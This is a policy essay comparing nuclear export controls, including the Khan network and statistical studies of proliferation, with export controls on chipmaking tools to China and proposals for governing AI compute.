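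The centrifuge design that Khan stole from Urenco was poor. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had already abandoned it when Khan took it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They did not explain why the engineers had chosen a given material or tolerance. The machine joined several rotor tubes with flexible bellows and ran above the speeds at which a long rotor starts to bend, so it had to pass through those speeds without breaking. Pakistan had been working on a simpler machine with a single short rotor and dropped it for Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges that other countries developed themselves.

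Khan's customers had even more trouble. He later said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical knowledge. Because the customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could also learn from the orders what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping to Libya. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and the seizure of its cargo helped end his business.

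Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. That is convincing for Libya, which never had a working plant. It is much less convincing for North Korea and Iran. North Korea chose Khan's better second design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, and Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. Both countries might have built simple machines sooner without Khan, but neither had shown that it could.

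### Four studies of nuclear supply

The main research on whether supply matters consists of two statistical studies of foreign help, a history of centrifuge programmes, and Koch's work on the pace of weapons programmes.

Kemp concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. The paper draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, Kemp adds that the research included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* puts the number of countries that had no outside help at 13 of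 the 20. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14, but that is the number that used only minimal technical and human resources.

In a report from around 1960, published by the National Security Archive (2012), Union Carbide had already judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. Kemp also accepts that controls have some use, because they force a country to spend time solving problems for itself and limit the performance of its machines. They can hurt most where a government is bad at running research, as in Libya and possibly Iraq.

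Kroenig asked whether countries that receive "sensitive" help are more likely to get the bomb. Sensitive help means help with bomb design, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. The data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. Kroenig used a statistical method called a hazard model to estimate how each factor changes the chance that a country that has not yet acquired the bomb will do so in a given year.

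| Comparison | Effect of sensitive help on the yearly risk |
| --- | --- |
| All countries, allowing for wealth, industry, rivals, allies and politics | 711 percent higher |
| Only countries with a weapons programme | 338 percent higher |
| Countries matched with similar ones that got no help | More than 1,200 percent higher |

These figures are imprecise because only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received such help. An increase of 711 percent makes the risk about eight times as high, but the standard error Kroenig reports implies a 95 percent range of about 2 to 28 times. Among countries with a weapons programme, the range is about 1.1 to 17 times. Such help therefore probably raises the risk, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

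Koch's 2014 study covers every country from 1939 onwards and also uses hazard models, both for the decision to start a weapons programme and for decisions to speed one up. Having a nuclear rival and having run a reactor most increased the chance of a start. A government was more likely to speed up if its nuclear agency was independent, and less likely if civilians had weak control over the military. Koch's later article, *Frustration and Delay* (2019), deals directly with export controls and argues that they can have important secondary effects on a programme even when they fail to stop it. A country that cannot buy the best equipment may lose years on a more expensive route.

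*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) uses more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to study civil nuclear help. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in it, especially if they also faced security threats. This applied even to research reactors and the training of scientists, which suppliers usually consider harmless. Koch's result about reactor experience and India's use of CIRUS are consistent with this.

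### Where the studies conflict, and how selection can mislead

Kemp's findings suggest that refusing help achieves little, while Kroenig's suggest that it achieves a great deal. The dates of their cases resolve part of the conflict. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and Israel assembled one in 1967, both before the period in which Kemp thinks the technical barrier fell. Of the countries in Kroenig's results that received help, only Pakistan got the bomb later. So foreign help could have been decisive in 1960 but only convenient by 1985.

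Kroenig's results also give some support to Kemp. Countries above a threshold of industrial capacity, measured by steel production and electricity capacity, had about thirty times the yearly risk of countries below it. This effect was larger than that of foreign help, and export controls on nuclear goods do not affect industrial capacity.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* challenges Kemp more directly, arguing that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign procurement. Kemp could reply that they bought parts abroad because that looked quicker. Pakistan might have settled the question if it had continued work on its simple centrifuge, but it abandoned that work after Khan arrived.

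The four studies compare countries that differed from the start, because help and controls were not assigned at random. Suppose that ten industrial countries each develop a centrifuge alone in 3 years, while ten poorer countries, which would have needed 20 years alone, take 12 with foreign help. Comparing the two groups would suggest that help adds 9 years, when it actually saved 8. Kemp's comparison of six years for Pakistan with two for other countries has this weakness, and Montgomery acknowledges that those who seek help are often the least able to use it. Kemp's count of 13 in 20 also covers only countries that developed centrifuges, so it cannot give the odds for a country that would have tried and failed.

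Kroenig's study could be biased the other way, because a government that badly wants the bomb looks harder for help and also works harder at everything else. The estimated effect of help falls from about eight times to four when the comparison includes only countries with weapons programmes, which suggests that some of the larger figure reflects determination. Matching similar countries raised the estimate again, but Kroenig could match them only on things like income and rivalries, not on how much each government wanted a bomb, for which there is no yearly measure.

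Kroenig lists South Korea as a country that wanted the bomb, got no sensitive help and did not succeed. But the United States made South Korea cancel the French plant and also threatened the relationship on which South Korea's security depended. Either could explain why it stopped. In a discussion published by ISSF, MacDonald sees the same difficulty in separating the effects of American sanctions from those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s.

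Fuhrmann's result has a similar problem, because a government that wants the option of building a bomb has a reason to sign civil nuclear agreements. Suppliers also choose their customers, and Kroenig notes that Fuhrmann also found that strategic concerns drive civil nuclear exports. If suppliers favour friends with dangerous neighbours, they favour countries that already have a motive to build weapons.

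Koch's findings create a problem for any measure of delay, including one based on Koch's own dates. A programme can slow down because a supplier refused a part or because its government lost interest. Pakistan sped up in 1975 and 1977 and slowed down in 1989, when its leaders thought they already had enough to deter an attack. Counting the years from the start of a programme to its first bomb would attribute the effects of all these decisions to export controls.

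### How much time Pakistan lost

Losing the French plant delayed Pakistan's plutonium much more than it delayed the bomb. Koch dates Pakistani plutonium production to 1998, about twenty years after France stopped carrying out the contract, but Pakistan had highly enriched uranium by 1983. If the French had finished the plant in 1980 and Pakistan had separated enough plutonium by 1981, it would have had bomb material only two years earlier than it did. The 1980 and 1981 dates are guesses, and Pakistan would also have had to take fuel from an inspected reactor and break its agreement with the IAEA, but the example still shows why closing one of two routes delays a bomb so little.

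Controls on parts may have delayed Pakistan by another few years, but no study isolates their effect. The flaws in Khan's design could have delayed it by about four years, if Pakistan could have matched the two-year average for simple machines. That delay came from a theft and a bad decision by Pakistan, so export controls explain little of it. The date Pakistan got the bomb is also uncertain, because Koch's table lists a deliverable bomb in 1986, while Kroenig dates the first assembled weapon to 1990. That difference is as large as most plausible estimates of the delay.

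### Advanced Chinese chips from immersion machines

China could not buy EUV machines, but SMIC learned to make advanced chips with the immersion machines it was allowed to import. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a new Huawei phone. In December 2025 it found that a later Huawei processor was made with a process roughly comparable to the 5-nanometre generation, though less dense than the versions from Samsung and the industry leader, Taiwan's TSMC.

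| Generation | TSMC, volume production | SMIC | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019, volume production | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023, in a phone | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025, in a phone | 5 years |

Going by these dates, the controls seem to have delayed SMIC by only about a year. That probably understates the delay, because SMIC's newest process does not fully match TSMC's, and SMIC might have narrowed the gap without the controls. The date a process first appears also doesn't show how many chips a factory can make or what they cost.

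Yield, the share of chips that work, is important for both. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of about 40 percent for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Large chips suffer most from defects. If defects fall at random on the wafer, a simple model gives

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a chip of 6 square centimetres, a yield of 20 percent implies 0.27 defects per square centimetre, and 40 percent implies 0.15. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre made on the same lines would go from 76 to 86 percent. SMIC could therefore supply phones fairly well while still wasting more than half of its large AI chips.

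Multiple patterning also uses up machine time. A layer that takes four exposures on an immersion machine needs four times as much scanning as a layer that takes one. Because yield is lower, the factory must also process more wafers for each good chip. The two effects multiply, which is one reason China's output of AI chips has been small. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and a shortage of suitable memory chips may also have held Huawei back.

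### Chinese toolmakers and the rule on buying at home

SMIC still depends heavily on foreign machines to make its advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that Chinese toolmakers increased their share of the Chinese market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, and their share of the world market from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. They did so mainly outside lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that analysts thought China could meet about half of its needs for cleaning tools and for tools that strip photoresist. It also reported that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, was testing etching tools on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines.

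Chinese lithography is much further behind. CSIS estimates that domestic production meets about 1 percent of China's need for lithography machines, but the estimate doesn't cover how advanced those machines are. In October 2025 the House committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV or EUV machine. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has to compete with ASML without ASML's experience of fixing faults in customers' factories.

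China introduced a rule in December 2025 to give its toolmakers more customers. CSIS says it requires chip factories to source at least half of their equipment domestically, with a goal of 50 percent domestic tooling by the end of the decade. Reuters reported that the rule was unpublished and applied to companies seeking approval for new capacity, and that officials relaxed it for advanced lines that needed tools China could not yet make. Samsung and SK Hynix got one-year waivers to import DUV machines for their Chinese factories.

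A 50 percent domestic share is a demanding target because the weakest category pulls down the average. Suppose lithography takes a quarter of a factory's equipment budget and all of that money goes to foreign suppliers. To reach 50 percent overall, the factory has to buy two-thirds of everything else from Chinese companies. The domestic share would reach 50 percent in about 2037 if it kept rising by as many percentage points a year as it did from 2020 to 2023, or in 2028 if it kept growing by about a third each year, as it did over that period. The target date, the end of the decade, falls between the two but closer to 2028.

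The rule also reduces what foreign governments can gain by allowing sales. Even where no export control applies, ASML and Tokyo Electron can now lose orders because China requires factories to buy domestic equipment.

### The reported EUV prototype

Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

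Some of its parts came from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. As with Pakistan's purchases, the buyer could not get the complete machine but could get some of what goes into it. An EUV machine is much harder to assemble this way. Its mirrors have to be extraordinarily smooth, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss, its only supplier of optics, stopped deliveries for long. The House committee says the lack of such optics has made Chinese toolmakers look for novel but less efficient solutions. It therefore recommends controls on the components of chipmaking tools as well as the tools themselves.

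A working light source is an early step. ASML shipped its first EUV test machines to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until 2019. The Chinese team can go faster because it knows the method works and has recruited people who have done it before. It also doesn't need to match ASML commercially, because even a machine that breaks down often and prints slowly would be useful to a government willing to pay for a few thousand wafers of AI chips.

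### Do controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Roger Dassen of ASML said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, as Stanciuc reported. ASML has billions of euros of Chinese sales at stake, so Dassen would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, but people without that stake make the same argument. CSIS shares the worry about DUV machines and adds that selling important technology preserves American leverage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites similar warnings from researchers who think Chinese buyers will "design out" American parts.

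The House committee answers that China decided to build its own machines long before the broad controls. A 2015 Chinese roadmap set targets of domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds, and the committee suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use. If so, tighter controls cannot make them spend much faster. The committee wants much wider controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

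The roadmap shows that China would have tried anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard. A government can finance a toolmaker, but the toolmaker also needs factories that will install its machines, put up with failures and report what went wrong. A chip company with free access to ASML and Lam has little reason to do that. Controls give it a stronger reason, because an inferior Chinese tool is better than a foreign one that may never arrive or may lose its supply of spare parts. Chinese toolmakers gained market share during the same years in which the controls expanded, which fits this explanation, though state subsidies also rose.

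Whether controls speed up substitution depends on what holds Chinese toolmakers back. Controls help them if they lack customers. If they lack optics, precise components or experienced engineers, an embargo on finished machines does not fill the gap, and controls on components slow them down. Etching and cleaning tools seem closer to the first case and lithography to the second. Chinese companies could buy most immersion machines until late 2023, and they still missed the target of making their own by 2025. China lost access to EUV machines several years earlier and reportedly had a prototype by 2025. This is weak evidence that a ban moved effort towards EUV, since engineers can build a prototype long before they have a product.

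Some of the evidence in this dispute is about other questions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty companies that found no harm to innovation from American chip controls, which is relevant to whether the controls damage companies' research but reveals little about Chinese toolmaking. It also cites a Brookings argument that chip shortages may speed up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Better software does not give China a lithography machine, though it can make each scarce chip more useful.

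Controls may be worth having even if they speed up substitution. Suppose that China wants 100 machines a year. Without controls, it buys all of them for 15 years and then makes its own. With controls, it gets only 40 a year but becomes self-sufficient after ten years. The controls deny it 600 machines in the first ten years but end its dependence five years early. A government worried mostly about the next decade would accept this, but one that wanted to be able to threaten a cutoff during a crisis in year 12 would not. Toolmakers would oppose the controls in either case, because they would lose 600 sales in the first ten years and up to 500 more in the next five.

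### China without the controls

The effect of the controls is easiest to imagine for EUV. SMIC had ordered a machine from ASML by 2018 and never received it. With EUV machines and ASML's engineers to maintain them, SMIC would probably have reached the 5-nanometre generation before 2025, and with much better yields. It might still not have caught up with TSMC, since Samsung and Intel fell behind even with EUV machines. But China could have made far more AI chips, at lower cost, than it did with immersion machines alone.

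The difference is smaller for ordinary tools, because Chinese factories could still buy $38 billion of foreign tools and services in 2024. In an open market, foreign toolmakers would also have sold more advanced tools, and sold more to companies such as SMIC and YMTC. Chinese toolmakers would probably have won fewer domestic orders, at least until the state made Chinese factories buy from them.

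## The argument that chip chokepoints are tighter than nuclear ones

At least twenty countries have developed gas centrifuges, while only one company sells EUV machines. Contrasts like this have led some writers on AI governance to think that governments could control advanced chips much as they control bomb material, and perhaps more easily. The full argument has five steps:

1. Fewer states hold the chip chokepoint than hold the nuclear one.
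2. Their tools are harder to copy than centrifuges or reprocessing plants.
3. The United States can make the other holders refuse sales, because their machines contain American components.
4. The holders can afford the sales they lose.
5. The chip chokepoint will therefore stay tight long enough to matter.

The conclusion also assumes that a country short of advanced chips will be short of advanced AI, which the first four steps leave out.

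### How writers on AI governance use the nuclear comparison

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check how countries regulate the largest AI training runs, and members would sell state-of-the-art AI chips in quantity only to countries that passed. According to Belfield, many steps of chip production have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The key chip companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield adds that this supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that buyers cannot stockpile chips for long because new generations soon make them obsolete.

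Belfield relies less on American enforcement and expects the other governments to take part because they share Washington's worries about China and value the alliance. On cost, Belfield points out that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips, though their share of the industry's revenue is far larger because they are so expensive. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for chips.

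In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model for tracking shipments and sharing information about suspicious buyers. But they want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and they hope China will help, as the Soviet Union and China once cooperated with the United States on controlling weapons of mass destruction. Their plan depends on chips being scarce and important, but not on China remaining unable to make lithography machines, so it lends little support to the present controls, which are aimed at China.

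*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives China an even larger role. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban the largest training runs and control exports of chips and chipmaking inputs. Tracking new chips would be feasible because few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number at fewer than 20.

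| Work | Who should go without | Premises it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield | Countries without approved AI regulation | Few holders, tools hard to copy, chips essential to AI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorists and small hostile states | Few chipmakers, chips essential to AI |
| Scher and colleagues | Everyone, for the largest training runs | Few chipmakers, chips essential to AI |

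AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. This overstates the nuclear cartel's control, because countries make both materials themselves. A state with uranium ore and enough home-built centrifuges needs nothing from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If nuclear controls have been useful despite that, chip controls do not have to be perfect to be useful either.

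### The number of suppliers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to each step in the production of AI. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, and advanced packaging, where one company does about 90 percent of the work, scores 8,100. High-bandwidth memory, which three companies make, scores 4,174. A nuclear dual-use good would score about 1,670 with six equal manufacturers and about 170 with 59.

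But these figures cover different kinds of goods. The nuclear count includes items such as valves and inverters, while the chip figures cover the most specialised steps. A lithography machine also contains ordinary parts that many companies make. And in the mid-1970s only French and West German companies offered reprocessing plants, so that market was about as concentrated as the one for immersion lithography machines, where the suppliers are ASML and Nikon. The figures are also for companies, although states issue the licences.

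The better defence of this premise is that chip tools are partly complementary, whereas a bomb-builder can choose between uranium and plutonium.

### Copying the tools

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. According to the report, republished by The Standard as *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), the maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first would go to leading Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC.

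These numbers are still small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's 130 a year. If ASML also sold about 130 immersion machines in 2024, China's 70 percent share was roughly 90. Twenty Chinese machines would meet less than a quarter of that demand even if they were as good as ASML's, and Reuters' source said the Chinese machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

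EUV is a stronger case for the premise. The Shanghai startup Langdao Silex recently presented a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant to convince Washington that its controls are pointless. That is a good reason to discount Langdao Silex's timetable, but less reason to discount the prototype in Shenzhen, which China did not announce.

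Whether controls speed up this work remains disputed. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that replacing foreign tools was already official policy before the American controls of April 2018. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a game-theoretic model suggesting that very strict controls can backfire. The premise looks sound for EUV into the 2030s, but it could fail for immersion machines around the end of this decade if Aishengna's production grows as planned and the machines work.

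### American enforcement

A law firm article, The Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls*, objects that the foreign direct product rule alienates allies and that companies can redesign their products without American parts. A complete redesign would take toolmakers a very long time, so alienating allies is the more serious problem in the short run. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, reported that the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act if it passed, and would consider countermeasures with the European Union (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

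Washington can use American components as leverage to press a government to adopt a rule, but it cannot control how carefully officials apply it. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that allies often lack equivalents of the foreign direct product rule and the Entity List, but generally have the power to impose some controls. How well those controls work also depends on whether governments are able and willing to enforce them. A licensing office that resents American pressure could interpret doubtful applications generously, and outsiders might not notice for years.

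The premise would also have seemed true of nuclear exports in the early 1970s, before European and Soviet enrichment plants weakened American control over the supply of reactor fuel. A new EUV light source would be much harder to develop than those plants were, so American leverage over ASML should last longer.

The United States can also change its policy, as it did for finished chips in January 2026. Sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 may now reach 50 percent of the equivalent American volume, according to *The economics of compute export controls*. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can reasonably ask why they should give up sales to protect a lead over China while Washington allows chip sales that narrow it.

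### The cost to the suppliers

ASML can currently afford restraint. Quell reports record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. If China provided a fifth of those sales, as ASML expects for the whole year, about €9.4 billion came from other countries. The West German reactor company Kraftwerk Union had no comparable boom to make up for losing Brazil. But ASML's position depends on continuing demand for AI chips. A slump would make Chinese orders more valuable just as other customers cut theirs.

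Retaliation is harder to plan for. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores close to 9,800 on Akimitsu's index, and China produces almost all of it. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first regulation on chipmaking tools, China announced that gallium exports would require licences. Gallium makes up a tiny part of the cost of the products that contain it, so a higher price would do little harm, but a cutoff could stop production.

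Other countries could replace China's gallium more easily than China could replace ASML's machines. Gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, which many countries have, and production is concentrated in China because China built the processing plants. Building plants elsewhere would still take time, so Dutch and Japanese ministers have to consider what would happen in the first year or two of a cutoff, even if their countries would be in the stronger position after ten years.

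### How long is long enough?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of AI capability with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of the computing power that an American company needs to train a model today. The Chinese company could train an equally capable model after about 25 months at the slower rate, or about seven at the faster rate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites this kind of adaptation, along with smuggling and weak enforcement, as a reason not to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint.

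But the American company can use better algorithms too. If both improve at the same rate, the Chinese company reaches its rival's current level in 25 months, though by then the American company will have advanced further. So the controls can preserve a lead for as long as the difference in computing power lasts, but they can keep a particular dangerous capability out of China for a few years at most, unless governments also slow research on algorithms.

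Higher costs can help preserve a lead. Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. If the cost estimate is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much. China may still be willing to pay this to catch up if its government considers AI vital.

### The main rival as a member or as the target

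The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Their cooperation was imperfect, but a country that wanted a reprocessing plant could not simply play one off against the other.

China has no such interest in keeping chipmaking tools from itself, and it is the country most likely to become a new supplier. If Aishengna's machines become good enough to export, China could sell them to Russia or Iran without breaking any promise to the present suppliers. The nuclear rules also offered most buyers a bargain in which they could import reactors if they accepted inspections. Belfield notes that the chip controls offer China no such bargain, whereas a Secure Chips Agreement would.

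A closer precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) find that CoCom did not keep the Soviet Union from getting key technologies, and that such regimes tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages defection. The chip controls have already expanded several times, and each expansion requires suppliers to give up more ordinary business. An article in Just Security draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War, arguing that controls work much better when a small group of like-minded countries coordinates them.

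Rules are easier to agree on when the rival is left out, which is why the Dutch and Japanese governments acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia and China made nuclear sales to India and Pakistan despite belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but their membership at least gave the other members a commitment to hold them to. China would be under no similar commitment as an exporter of chipmaking tools.

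### Many small buyers or one large one

The research institute SIPRI distinguishes export control regimes, in which suppliers agree on common criteria for approving sales, from sanctions, which aim to change the behaviour of a particular state or buyer. The nuclear guidelines are the first kind. The Dutch and Japanese chip rules have the same form, but in practice they mostly target one country.

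That country is large enough to pay for its own industry. Suppose a new lithography machine costs $10 billion to develop. Development then adds $1 billion to the cost of each machine for a country that needs ten, but only about $11 million for a country that needs 90 a year for ten years. Pakistan could never have justified such an investment, but it did not have to, because a centrifuge plant that can supply one bomb a year is cheap.

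Suppliers also lose more money when they refuse a large buyer. France gave up a contract worth about $60 million when it withdrew from Pakistan's reprocessing plant, while China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. Among nuclear buyers, Brazil came closest to China's commercial importance with its order for eight reactors, which West Germany did not refuse.

China's size also helps the suppliers. A few smuggled machines make little difference to a country that large, and officials can concentrate on one destination and the routes to it. Nuclear suppliers had to watch many possible buyers, as well as third countries such as Malaysia.

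### Designs that stay and machines that need service

Nuclear suppliers could not take back the French reprocessing plant drawings that Pakistan kept, or the centrifuge designs that Khan passed to other countries.

A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and regular adjustment, so its maker keeps some control after the sale. Suppose a factory has 100 machines and, without the maker's help, a fifth of those still working break down each year. It would have 80 working machines after one year and 51 after three. Its engineers could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines, but that would not let the factory expand. American rules already limit servicing at restricted factories, and the MATCH Act would extend such limits to the allies.

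Power reactors need fuel for decades, which gave nuclear suppliers similar leverage. That leverage achieved little at Tarapur, because France, China and Russia took over in turn after the United States stopped deliveries. A buyer's continuing need for supplies therefore gives a supplier leverage only if nobody else can provide them. ASML's machines meet that condition better than Tarapur's reactors did, although independent engineers can do some repairs.

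The threat to stop servicing also loses force when a government uses it or talks about it for too long. Chinese factories can stock up on parts, train their own repair staff and order from Aishengna, whose machines would be more attractive if ASML's became unreliable. Some knowledge of chipmaking tools also spreads as permanently as a centrifuge design, since tighter Dutch rules cannot take back what the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen already know.

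### Three years of evidence against fifty

The Japanese and Dutch chip-tool controls have been in force for a little over three years. Three years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met, it had published its guidelines, France had stopped carrying out its contract with Pakistan, and nobody had shown that a member had broken the rules. But Pakistan was already buying centrifuge parts that the group's control list left out, and the first clear defection by a member, Russia's delivery to Tarapur, did not come until 2001.

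That was 23 years after the guidelines were published. If defections happened at random, once every 23 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first three years would be 88 percent. The lack of a proven defection from the chip agreement is therefore almost no evidence that it is stronger. A short record can also make an agreement look worse than it is, because its members have had little time to fix its flaws. The nuclear suppliers took until 1992 to require full-scope safeguards, while the Dutch government extended its rule to older immersion machines after one year.

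### What bomb material and computing power do

A country with enough plutonium for a few bombs has most of the deterrent it wants, and the material will last for decades. AI Frontiers points out that the strategic value of AI grows more continuously, since better systems are more useful and no single point marks when a country "has" AI. This makes partial denial more worthwhile for chips. Halving a country's supply of computing power slows its AI companies, whereas a country with 20 bombs would keep most of its deterrent even if it lost half its plutonium.

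The products of computing power spread far more easily than bombs do. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The finished model is a file of perhaps a terabyte, which anyone who obtains it can copy. A bomb-builder needs the plutonium itself, but a Chinese company can rent chips in another country over the internet, so keeping chips out of China does not always keep their computing power from Chinese users.

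Inspectors would also have a harder job with chips than with nuclear material. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent of the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes. India's "peaceful" explosion showed that the nuclear distinction was never that sharp. Still, an inspector at an enrichment plant can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 percent or 90. The same chips can train a model for drug research one month and a military model the next, and examining the chips would not reveal the change.
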